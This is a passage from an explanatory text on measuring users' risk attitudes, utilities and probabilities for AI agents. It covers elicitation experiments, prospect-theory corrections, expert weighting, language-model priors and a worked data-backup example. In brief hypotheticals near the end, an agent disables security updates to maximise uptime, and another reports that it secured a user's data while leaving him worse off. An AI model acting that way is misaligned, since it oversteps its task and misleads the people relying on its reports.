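With their estimates of r = 0.269 and a = 0.029, the coefficient of relative risk aversion rises with the size of the prize, from about 0.3 at $2 to 0.6 at $40 and 1.2 at $180. So a user's answers about small sums are a poor guide to how they would treat large ones, and asking them to imagine the large sums doesn't fix this. All the prizes were gains, so the experiment doesn't show how people would answer questions about losing something they already have.

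### Many methods, the same people

In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 each spent a day taking tests of risk-taking. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six tasks in which their choices affected their pay. One was the Holt and Laury list. In another, people earned points by pumping up an on-screen balloon and lost them if it burst. In a third, they turned over cards for small gains until they stopped or hit a loss.

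The balloon task classified everybody as risk-averse, but the card task classified 79% as risk-seeking. Only 13% of people were risk-averse in all six tasks or risk-seeking in all six, about what chance would produce given how many people each task put in each category.

Besides giving different estimates of how cautious people were overall, the tasks mostly differed on who was more cautious than whom. Correlations between pairs of tasks, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, with a median of 0.11.

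*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared 39 measures of risk preference in the same participants, including questionnaires in which people describe their own willingness to take risks and reports of actual habits such as smoking and gambling. After six months, 109 participants repeated all the measures. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures from long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents.

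| | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation among self-descriptions | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Average correlation among reported habits | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Average correlation among behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Average correlation between self-descriptions and tasks | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Reliability of self-descriptions | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reliability of reported habits | 0.65 | 0.60 |
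| Reliability of behavioural tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The two sets of reliability figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is the correlation between two sessions six months apart and the second is a model's estimate of how much of the variation between people isn't random error. The behavioural tasks are the least reliable by both measures. This is awkward for the many economists who distrust what people say about themselves and prefer to observe choices with money at stake.

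An unreliable measure can't correlate strongly with anything, so unreliability could be hiding real agreement between methods. The standard correction divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Using the averages from the first column, this raises the correlation between two behavioural tasks from 0.08 to 0.08/0.46, or about 0.17, which is still low. When Frey and colleagues applied the correction to each pair of measures, the gap between self-descriptions and tasks remained. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Measures agreed better when they were of the same type and concerned the same part of life, such as health or investment.

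In a smaller experiment, reported in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) measured the risk attitudes of 198 students with four methods, including Holt and Laury's, and converted each answer into an interval for r. The intervals were compatible in fewer than half of the comparisons, roughly what random answers would have produced. But after each task the students rated how risky their choice had been, and these ratings tracked the risks they had taken, so they apparently knew they were taking more risk in one task than in another. They may have wanted to, in which case it is a mistake to assume that they should have one attitude to every kind of gamble.

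### One plain question

A much cheaper method is to ask people how willing they are to take risks in general. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, asks this on a scale from 0 to 10. *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2011) used answers from about 22,000 people to compare this question with others about specific areas of life, such as driving, and with one about investing hypothetical lottery winnings. The general question was the best all-round predictor of behaviour such as holding shares, being self-employed and smoking, although a specific question often predicted behaviour better in its own area. In a separate experiment with about 450 adults, answers to the general question also predicted choices between a paid lottery and a sure sum.

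This result is compatible with the weak correlations from Basel and Berlin, because even a modest relationship stands out clearly in a sample of 22,000. Such a relationship is useful for predicting how groups will behave, but much less useful for predicting how one person will. The people in the survey also reported their own behaviour, so someone who likes to appear daring could exaggerate both their self-description and their behaviour. Self-descriptions may still have an advantage over laboratory tasks because people can draw on years of remembered decisions, an explanation Frey and colleagues offer for their own results. From their 39 measures, they extracted a general factor, a single score for what the measures had in common. It came mostly from self-descriptions and reported habits, and had a test-retest correlation of 0.85.

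The answer to the plain question only ranks users from timid to bold, so an agent can't use it as a utility. To calculate anything from it, the agent would need a second study linking answers on the scale to values of r, and the weak correlations suggest that the answers would predict r only roughly.

### Outcomes without a price

Price lists work for money because everyone can compare $2 with $3.85. Many outcomes that matter to people have no price, and health economists have the most experience measuring them. To compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it, they need a number for how good life is in a given state of health, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

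In the standard gamble, a person chooses between staying in their current state of health for certain and accepting a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. Suppose someone with chronic knee pain imagines an operation that succeeds with probability p and is otherwise immediately fatal. The interviewer varies p until the person finds the two options equally good. If this happens at p = 0.90, the utility of living with the pain is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90.

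The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The same person might compare ten years with knee pain to fewer years in full health. If eight healthy years seem just as good, living with knee pain has a value of 8/10 = 0.80.

The two methods are supposed to measure the same thing, but the standard gamble usually gives the higher number, as in this invented example. Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004) found this pattern in *Correcting Biases in Standard Gamble and Time Tradeoff Utilities*, when they asked 45 healthy people to value six states of rheumatoid arthritis by both methods. The difference matters in practice because curing the knee pain for ten years is worth as much as one extra year of healthy life at 0.90, but two at 0.80.

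Dividing eight by ten assumes that every year of life adds the same utility, which could explain part of the gap. If the utility of life years followed a square-root curve, the knee pain would have a value of √8/√10 = 0.89, very close to the standard gamble result. But when van Osch and colleagues corrected the time trade-off scores using their estimates of how participants valued additional years, the scores barely changed.

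An agent that handles private data faces the same difficulty, because having a stranger read one's mailbox has no market price. In the earlier example, a user judged a guaranteed leak to be as bad as a 30% chance of losing every file. This was in effect a standard gamble, so its answer of 0.7 is open to the same doubts.

### Loss aversion and probability weighting

The leading explanation for the high scores comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose between gambles. Unlike expected utility theory, it assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, and that they don't weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

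Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value of a gain or loss as

v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss

The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion: a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. The weight of an outcome with probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. (With several gains or several losses, the theory applies this function to cumulative probabilities.) A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, and a 90% chance gets only 0.71. People therefore tend to overreact to small chances and to undervalue an outcome that is likely but not certain. The numbers are medians from just 25 graduate students, so they are only rough guides to anyone else.

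Both effects raise the score in a standard gamble. Someone who takes life with knee pain as their reference point will see full health as a gain and death as a loss, and will weigh the loss more heavily. They will also underweight a 90% chance of success. So they demand a higher chance of success before accepting the operation, which the interviewer interprets as a higher utility for life with knee pain. Van Osch and colleagues conclude that uncorrected standard gamble scores are too high.

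Holt and Laury report a similar effect in studies of prices. People ask a high price to sell a lottery but offer a low price to buy it. If these prices are interpreted as certainty equivalents, people look risk-seeking when selling and risk-averse when buying.

Prospect theory doesn't yield a stable personal profile, though. Pedroni and colleagues estimated its parameters separately for each participant in three of their tasks, and the correlations between tasks were no higher than 0.12. The median loss-aversion factor was 1.36 in one lottery task and 1.64 in another, but 0.43 in the card task, which would mean that people cared less about losses than about gains in that task.

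### Preference reversals

Another line of evidence comes from asking about the same two bets in two ways. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used pairs such as these:

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
- an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50

Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the first but ask a higher price for the second. No utility function can fit both answers, because it would have to rank each bet above the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic, who discovered these reversals in 1971, argued that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they name a price in dollars, and more to the probability of winning when they choose between bets.

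An economist can object that people just make mistakes. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) works out how far this objection goes. Suppose everyone in a group slightly prefers the safer of two bets. When they choose between the bets carefully, 90% might pick the safer one, but if they find pricing harder and make more errors, perhaps only 60% will price it higher. The group would then seem less risk-averse even though nobody's preference had changed.

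O'Donoghue and colleagues then checked 323 published experiments. In most of them, people seemed more cautious when choosing than when stating values, but under the strictest assumptions only 20% of the experiments were clearly incompatible with stable preferences plus error.

They got a different answer from data that linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations. They divided these data into 84 groups and, assuming that tastes and errors both follow a bell curve, rejected the hypothesis that preferences were stable in about 80% of them. Noise can explain much of the older evidence, but it doesn't explain everything. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half, so an agent can't fix the problem by adding a standard amount of caution to every stated value.

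### Do people have the preferences before anyone asks?

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) drew the more radical conclusion that people often build a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. On this view, the price list and the balloon task give different results because they lead people to construct different preferences.

Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation* (1991) describes a range of positions on how fully formed people's preferences are. At one end, people have a ready answer to any clear question. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new case. Most people are probably somewhere in between, with firmer preferences about things whose consequences they have experienced. A user may know how annoying a slow computer is but have no settled view about a data leak if they have never experienced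 one.

The experiments can't easily distinguish the view that people construct their preferences from rival explanations. Holzmeister and Stefan point out that researchers have to assume the methods all measure the same thing to test whether preferences are stable, and have to assume preferences are stable to test the methods. Low correlations between methods therefore don't prove on their own that people have no underlying attitude to risk. The general factor in Frey and colleagues' data suggests that they do have one, at least in the broad sense of "I am a cautious person".

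The disagreement affects what an agent should do. If preferences exist but questions measure them badly, the agent should correct the answers. If the questions help create the preferences, there may be no underlying preference to correct towards, and the agent has to choose a fair way of helping the user think, because its choice of question will partly determine the answer.

### Correcting the answers

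Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, suggest working backwards from a biased answer. Suppose the user takes the sure outcome, with utility U, as the reference point. The gamble's good outcome is then a gain of 1 − U and its bad outcome a loss of U. If the user finds the gamble and the sure outcome equally good at probability p, prospect theory gives

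w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p) × U

with w⁺ as the weighting function for gains and w⁻ as the one for losses. Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p))

For the user who judged a 30% chance of losing every file to be as bad as a leak that was sure to happen, p is 0.7, and the corrected utility is 0.53/(0.53 + 2.25 × 0.33) = 0.42. The correction puts the leak 0.58 below the best outcome instead of 0.30, which makes it look almost twice as bad.

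In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, such corrections removed the discrepancies between utilities from two kinds of gamble question. That is good evidence for using them on averages, but for one user the result depends heavily on a loss-aversion factor that nobody has measured reliably. The leak's utility is 0.50 if the factor is 1.64 instead of 2.25, and 0.79 if it is the card task's 0.43. The correction also treats loss aversion as an error, and a user who really would suffer more from a loss than they would enjoy an equal gain could reasonably object.

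### Questions that avoid the bias

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) introduced the trade-off method, which measures a person's utilities without estimating how they distort probabilities, because the distortion cancels out.

An interviewer might begin with a coin flip that pays €100 on heads and €20 on tails. A second coin flip pays only €10 on tails, and the person says what it would have to pay on heads to be equally good. Call the answer x₁. The interviewer then replaces the €100 with x₁ and asks again, which gives x₂. If π is the weight the person gives to heads, and 1 − π the weight they give to tails, the two answers mean that

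π × (U(x₁) − U(100)) = (1 − π) × (U(20) − U(10))

π × (U(x₂) − U(x₁)) = (1 − π) × (U(20) − U(10))

The right-hand sides are identical, so the step from €100 to x₁ adds exactly as much utility as the step from x₁ to x₂, whatever π is. A person with a square-root curve who weights both sides equally would answer €128 and €159. If they gave heads a weight of only 0.42, they would answer €139 and €185. Both sets of answers lie on the same square-root curve, because the two steps in each set add equal utility.

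This method deals with probability weighting more cleanly than a correction based on other people's averages, but each question depends on the answer before it, so an early mistake affects all the later answers. The outcomes must also vary smoothly, as money and hours of lost work do. A leaked mailbox has no obvious scale of this kind, so an agent would first have to find the user's curve for money or time, then ask how much money or time the user would give up to prevent the leak. The method also can't help if the user is inventing preferences while answering.

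### Averaging and keeping a range

Averaging answers to repeated questions reduces random error. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, used three kinds of question to study gambles with uncertain probabilities. When people answered each kind once, test-retest correlations over about nine days ranged from 0.20 to 0.56. In a later experiment with seven versions of each question, the correlations for the averaged answers ranged from 0.31 to 0.75. Agreement between two of the methods also rose, from 0.05–0.29 to 0.36–0.67. The later experiment used different people and a wider range of probabilities, so averaging may not explain all of the improvement.

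Averaging does less to make different methods agree or to predict behavior outside the laboratory. In *External Validity of Risk Elicitation*, Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2025) followed 161 people for two weeks, alternating tasks and questionnaires from day to day. Each evening, the participants recorded the risks they had taken or avoided. Combining answers over time made the measures far more repeatable, but it only slightly improved the agreement between methods and the match with daily risk-taking, which Crosetto and colleagues still describe as "abysmally low". Averaging several methods can also hide a real difference, as when a user who is bold with money and timid about privacy gets a score in between that is wrong for both.

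The remaining option is to keep the uncertainty. An agent can use a range for each utility, wide enough to cover the results different methods would give, and check whether its choice changes anywhere within that range. Preset risk levels are a coarser version of this. For example, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes hypothetical travel assistants that are risk-averse, less risk-averse and risk-neutral.

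Suppose cloud backup would cut the yearly chance of losing every file by 4 percentage points but raise the chance of a leak by 3. If losing every file has utility 0 and having no trouble has utility 1, the backup changes expected utility by 0.04 − 0.03 × (1 − U), where U is the utility of a leak. This is positive for every U between 0 and 1, so the agent can recommend the backup without settling whether U is 0.42 or 0.70. If the chance of a leak rises by 7 points instead, the backup is worthwhile only when U is above 0.43. The uncorrected answer of 0.70 then favours the backup and the corrected answer of 0.42 narrowly opposes it, so the agent has reason to ask the user about this particular choice.

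## Getting probabilities from experts, records and language models

Probabilities are easier to test than utilities. If a technician says that a backup has a 90% chance of restoring correctly, someone can try to restore it. No such test can show whether a leaked mailbox has a utility of 0.42 or 0.70. A single restore proves little, because a backup with a 90% chance still fails one time in ten, but checking a hundred such forecasts gives a good idea of how far to trust the technician.

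### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 80% of a company's backups restore correctly, someone who gives each one an 80% chance of restoring correctly is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide which to replace.

A scoring rule also rewards distinguishing good backups from bad ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 that a backup will work scores 0.01 if it works and 0.81 if it fails.

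The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their lowest (best) average score by stating what they believe. Suppose the technician believes that a backup has a 70% chance of working. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while saying either 90% or 50% gives 0.25. If the rule used the absolute difference instead of its square, the technician would expect 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would do better by exaggerating.

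### An interview that ends in a prior

If a company has logged its restores, an agent can simply count the failures. An analyst interviews an expert when there are no records, or when the records come from very different circumstances. Two well-known protocols for this are the Stanford Research Institute's probability-encoding procedure from the 1970s and SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework of the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan. A simplified SHELF interview with the technician might go like this:

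1. The analyst defines the quantity so precisely that two people checking it would get the same number. "How reliable are the backups?" won't do. "Of the next 1,000 attempts to restore a file from this company's backups, what share will fail?" will.
2. The analyst asks for the extremes first. The technician says that anything below 1% or above 30% would be very surprising, and explains what could cause each. People who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it, which makes their range too narrow.
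3. The analyst asks for quantiles. The technician thinks the true share is as likely to be above 9% as below it, so 9% is the median. Splitting each half again in the same way gives 5% and 14%.
4. The analyst fits a probability distribution to these three numbers.
5. The analyst describes what the distribution implies, and the technician corrects it if it seems wrong.

For a share between 0 and 1, the usual choice in step 4 is a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1). With a = 2 and b = 18, the quartiles are 5.1%, 8.7% and 13.6%, which round to the technician's three answers. This distribution is the prior, and its mean is a/(a + b) = 10%.

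In step 5, the analyst might point out that the curve implies a 1 in 20 chance that more than 23% of restores fail. This check matters because all three answers came from the middle of the range, while an agent's choice of backup system may depend most on the chance of a high failure rate.

### Weighting experts by their record

Experts differ greatly in how well they answer such questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies in which 530 experts gave percentiles for quantities in their own fields. For about three-quarters of the experts, a standard statistical test would reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that they were well calibrated.

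The classical model, which Roger Cooke has developed since the 1980s, turns these differences into weights. Each expert first answers perhaps ten calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each one. These cut the range of possible values into four parts, and for a calibrated expert the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If p stands for these expected shares, s for the observed shares and N for the number of questions, the analyst calculates

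2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

For a calibrated expert, this follows roughly a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a result at least this large. If the truth falls in the four parts 0, 5, 4 and 1 times in ten questions, the accuracy is 0.68. If it falls in them 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, and so is outside the expert's 90% range six times, the accuracy is 0.002.

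The analyst then multiplies each expert's accuracy score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the rest are weighted in proportion to the product. Information scores vary much less than accuracy scores, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

The final answer is a weighted average of the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead is a common mistake. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider unlikely. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to the true figure of 200.

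*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally in 33 studies. Performance weights scored higher in 32 studies when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, and in 26 when 80% of the questions were used to set the weights and the rest to test them. Cooke and colleagues later updated the second result to 42 of 49 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges. Average statistical accuracy on the test questions was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54), so equal weights might be a reasonable choice for an agent whose main goal is to avoid nasty surprises.

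Critics have questioned this evidence since 2008, when Robert Clemen retested 14 earlier studies. He removed one question at a time, set the weights using the remaining questions, and predicted the answer to the one he had removed. Performance weights did better in nine of the studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

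Cooke replies that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weights, and their combined forecast gives tails a probability of 0.5. Removing one tails result makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the weighted forecast gives that result a probability of only 0.32. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2015) responded to another critique, by Bolger and Rowe, by pointing to public data on experts' performance that the critique had not used.

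The coin argument is sound, but the newer tests have their own weaknesses. With ten calibration questions, only two are left for testing. In a study of ice sheets, seven of the eight experts who ever received any weight could get none or all of it, depending on which questions were used to set the weights. Cooke also devised the method, and the tests mostly measure its performance with the score it is designed to improve.

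Shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times gives better evidence that experts really differ. If the differences were just noise, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This supports measuring experts' performance, although it doesn't prove that the weights improve answers to the questions people care about.

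Most of the improvement in point forecasts comes from averaging experts' distributions instead of their medians, which doesn't require weighting experts by performance. In data from Cooke and colleagues, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error with performance weights. The error with equal weights was therefore only about 13% larger than with performance weights.

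### Asking a language model for a prior

Expert interviews take time, so researchers have tried asking language models instead. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) did this for simple predictive models in medicine. One task was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia using sensors in their homes. The predictive model has a coefficient for each sensor reading, which measures how strongly that reading, such as getting up at night, points to an infection. The prior is a distribution over these coefficients.

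Capstick and colleagues had a language model rephrase a set of instructions to produce 100 versions. For each version, a language model estimated every coefficient and gave a standard deviation, and the 100 answers together formed the prior. The infection data covered 371 labelled days from 78 people and were private, so the language models couldn't have memorised them. With the new prior, about 15 labelled days were enough to match the best accuracy the team reached without it 220 days later. But on a public heart disease dataset, the prior from GPT-3.5-turbo was no better than an uninformative one.

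*How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) reports that models of adverse events in clinical trials, using priors from a language model and 80% of the data, did at least as well as a conventional meta-analytic approach using all the data.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured the value of such priors more directly in *OpenEstimate*. They asked models for 178 statistics that were unlikely to appear in any text, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Overall, a prior was worth about five random observations. On health questions, OpenAI's o4-mini beat an estimate from five people 74% of the time and an estimate from 30 people 38% of the time. On job-market questions, the figures were 37% and 9%. Asking for quantiles, as a human interviewer would, made no important difference.

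The models' stated uncertainty is much worse than their best guesses. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95% intervals on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. Depending on the model and its settings, the intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, and longer reasoning didn't consistently improve this. Hobor and colleagues improved coverage with conformal prediction. They used 30% of the answers to find how much wider the intervals had to be to contain the truth 95% of the time, then widened the remaining intervals by the same factor. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases, but like Cooke's method, it requires questions with known answers.

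The most demanding test so far is in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026). AutoElicit's main comparison was with a fixed, uninformative prior, but conventional priors whose width adapts to the data are harder to beat. Zou and Liu compared a language model's priors with the best conventional priors on 18 datasets selected by a rule fixed in advance. With 20 data points, the language model's priors clearly reduced prediction error on six datasets (by 1.7% to 7.4%), increased it on four (by 8.8% to 57%), and made little difference on the other eight.

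Memorised data can't explain all of the successes. On New York home sales from May and June 2026, too recent to be in the model's training data, the prior cut the error by 5.8% with 20 sales and 2.2% with 50, but no longer helped with 100. On three problems based on formulas that Zou and Liu didn't give the model, the model got the direction of every real effect right but the sizes wrong.

Asking again doesn't help much, because the errors are nearly the same each time, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrases and two companies' models. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. This is a problem for AutoElicit's 100 rephrasings. Much of the shared error arises because the models estimate each feature's effect separately, without holding the others fixed. For example, large houses and houses with many rooms both sell for more, but an extra room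 may add little to the price if the size stays the same. An agent that treated the 20 answers as coming from 20 independent experts would become very confident in the same mistake. Most of these experiments used a small, cheap Google model, so stronger models may make smaller errors.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent also needs an estimate of how likely its own work is to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 programming tasks and had a second agent, built on the same model, forecast whether each attempt would pass the tests. The second agent made forecasts before the work began and after reviewing the finished code. In another version of the review, it was told to look for bugs first.

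| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after a review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Brier score after a review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score from always stating the actual success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

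Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than any of these agents. The reviewers also had trouble telling good work from bad. Given one success and one failure, they gave the success the higher forecast only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The three models' forecasts before the work agreed in direction on 87% of the tasks but were right on just 13% of those, so agreement between models is poor evidence that a job will go well.

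*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports overconfidence in GPT-5.1 agents on all five of its benchmarks. Newer models succeed more often, which may have narrowed the gap between forecasts and results, but an agent's measured success rate on similar tasks is still a safer starting point than its own forecast. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction based on past results cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but such a correction can't make the model better at telling good work from bad.

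### How quickly data override a prior

The strength of a Beta prior is easy to state as a number of imagined observations. The technician's prior, with a = 2 and b = 18, has the same effect as having already seen 20 restores, two of which failed. After n real restores, the new estimate is

(a + failures) / (a + b + n)

If 9 of the next 30 restores fail, the estimate rises from 10% to 11/50 = 22%. The prior counts as 20 imagined restores, so it has 20/50 of the weight and the data have 30/50. The two would have equal weight after 20 real restores.

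Records fit into the same formula. Logs of 200 restores at other companies could count as 200 observations, or as only 20 if those companies use very different equipment. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses survey data to form a prior over a new user's preferences.

Suppose the true failure rate is 30%, and three people all start with an estimate of 10% but differ in how confident they are in it. If exactly 30% of the real restores fail, their estimates change as follows.

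| Imagined observations in the prior | After 10 restores | After 30 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 27% | 29% |
| 20 | 17% | 22% | 27% |
| 200 | 11% | 13% | 17% |

The first person needs 45 restores to get within two percentage points of the truth, the second needs 180 and the third needs 1,800. Overconfidence can therefore do more damage than a bad first guess. If language models' priors are worth about five observations, as Renda and colleagues found, an agent should give them roughly that weight, regardless of the model's stated confidence. Nobody should set a prior to exactly zero, because no amount of data can then raise it.

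The number of imagined observations measures a prior's strength, not its quality. In *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025) criticize most ways of calculating it for treating every prior as beneficial, even one that conflicts with the data. As one remedy, Zou and Liu kept the language model's best guesses but set the prior's width, and so its strength, according to how well those guesses fitted the observations. On one air-quality dataset, this reduced the extra error caused by a bad prior from 17.5% to 4.3%.

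Updating the probabilities outside the language model is also safer. When Capstick and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 25 examples, its predictions changed roughly as probability theory requires on a diabetes task but not on a heart disease task. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) recommends a separate controller that stores the probabilities and updates them from measured outcomes.

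A poor prior soon stops mattering for common events such as failed restores, but for rare ones it may matter for as long as the user owns the computer. If something has a 1% chance of happening each year, a user who starts with the technician's prior of 10% and then has ten years without trouble will still put the chance at 2/30, or about 7%. One household's experience corrects the error too slowly, so the agent needs records from many other people.

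## "Secure my data", worked through with numbers

A self-employed wedding photographer in England gives an AI agent access to her laptop and cloud accounts and types "secure my data". The laptop holds the only complete set of her pictures, along with clients' addresses, contracts and invoices. The agent could switch on a cloud backup in a minute, but whether it should depends on how much she would mind losing the files and how much she would mind a stranger reading them. The probabilities and values below are illustrative unless sourced.

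### Giving "secure" some units

The agent can start from the federal standard's categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under the standard's definitions, as quoted by Clayton State University, destroying information is a loss of integrity and disrupting access to it is a loss of availability. Pictures on a dead disk therefore come under integrity, and pictures behind a forgotten password come under availability. The photographer has lost the pictures in both cases, so it makes more sense to group them as permanent losses and keep availability for temporary interruptions.

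Money and her own time matter too, since she will probably abandon a system that takes an hour a week. That gives five attributes.

| Objective | Attribute, measured over the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Number of clients whose files an outsider reads |
| Integrity | Number of pictures she can never open again |
| Availability | Working hours without access to files that she later gets back |
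| Low cost | Pounds spent on storage and software |
| Low effort | Hours spent on setting up, passwords and checks |

The time span matters as much as the unit. A 3% chance of a leak in one year becomes a 26% chance over ten years if the yearly risk stays the same.

An agent that protected only one of these attributes could do real harm. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime. It might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

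To keep the arithmetic short, the rest of the example mostly uses two events: a permanent loss of all the pictures and a leak of all the client files.

### Three options and two owners

The agent could leave things as they are. It could switch on an ordinary cloud backup, which makes permanent loss unlikely but gives intruders a second place to steal the files from. Or it could set up a backup and encrypt both it and the laptop's disk with a key only the photographer holds. Encryption protects the files in both places, but nobody can recover them if she loses the key.

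Suppose she would find losing every picture as bad as losing £20,000, and a leak as bad as losing £5,000. A counsellor with the same equipment might swap the two values, because he could rewrite most of his notes but could never undo a leak.

| | Do nothing | Cloud backup | Encrypted backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of permanent loss in a year | 4% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Chance of a leak in a year | 2% | 3% | 0.5% |
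| Photographer's expected loss | £900 | £230 | £325 |
| Counsellor's expected loss | £600 | £620 | £175 |

For example, the photographer's figure for cloud backup is 0.004 × £20,000 + 0.03 × £5,000 = £230. These calculations use expected utility, with utility linear in money, so they describe risk-neutral owners.

The photographer should choose the cloud backup and the counsellor the encrypted one, although they made the same request and face the same probabilities. An agent that gave everybody a cloud backup would leave the counsellor slightly worse off than if it had done nothing, while reporting that it had secured his data.

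Cost and effort don't change either recommendation here. Suppose the cloud backup costs £100 a year and takes an hour of the owner's time, while the encrypted one costs £80 and takes two hours. If an hour is worth £20, each comes to £120. The photographer's totals are then £350 for the cloud backup and £445 for the encrypted one, and the counsellor's are £740 and £295.

### One question in place of a utility function

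The agent can rule out doing nothing without asking about values, because the encrypted backup lowers both chances and is worth its £120 to both owners. That leaves two backups. Let L be how bad a permanent loss would be and K how bad a leak would be. The cloud backup has the lower expected loss if

0.004 × L + 0.03 × K < 0.015 × L + 0.005 × K

which simplifies to

0.025 × K < 0.011 × L, or L/K > 2.27

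The cloud backup is better only if a permanent loss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a leak. The ratio is 4 for the photographer and 0.25 for the counsellor. The agent could ask whether losing all the files for good would be more than twice as bad as a stranger reading them. An answer like "far worse" or "no, the leak would be worse" is enough for it to choose. The agent doesn't need to value either harm in pounds, or to have the curves and constants that Keeney spent hours getting from Nair.

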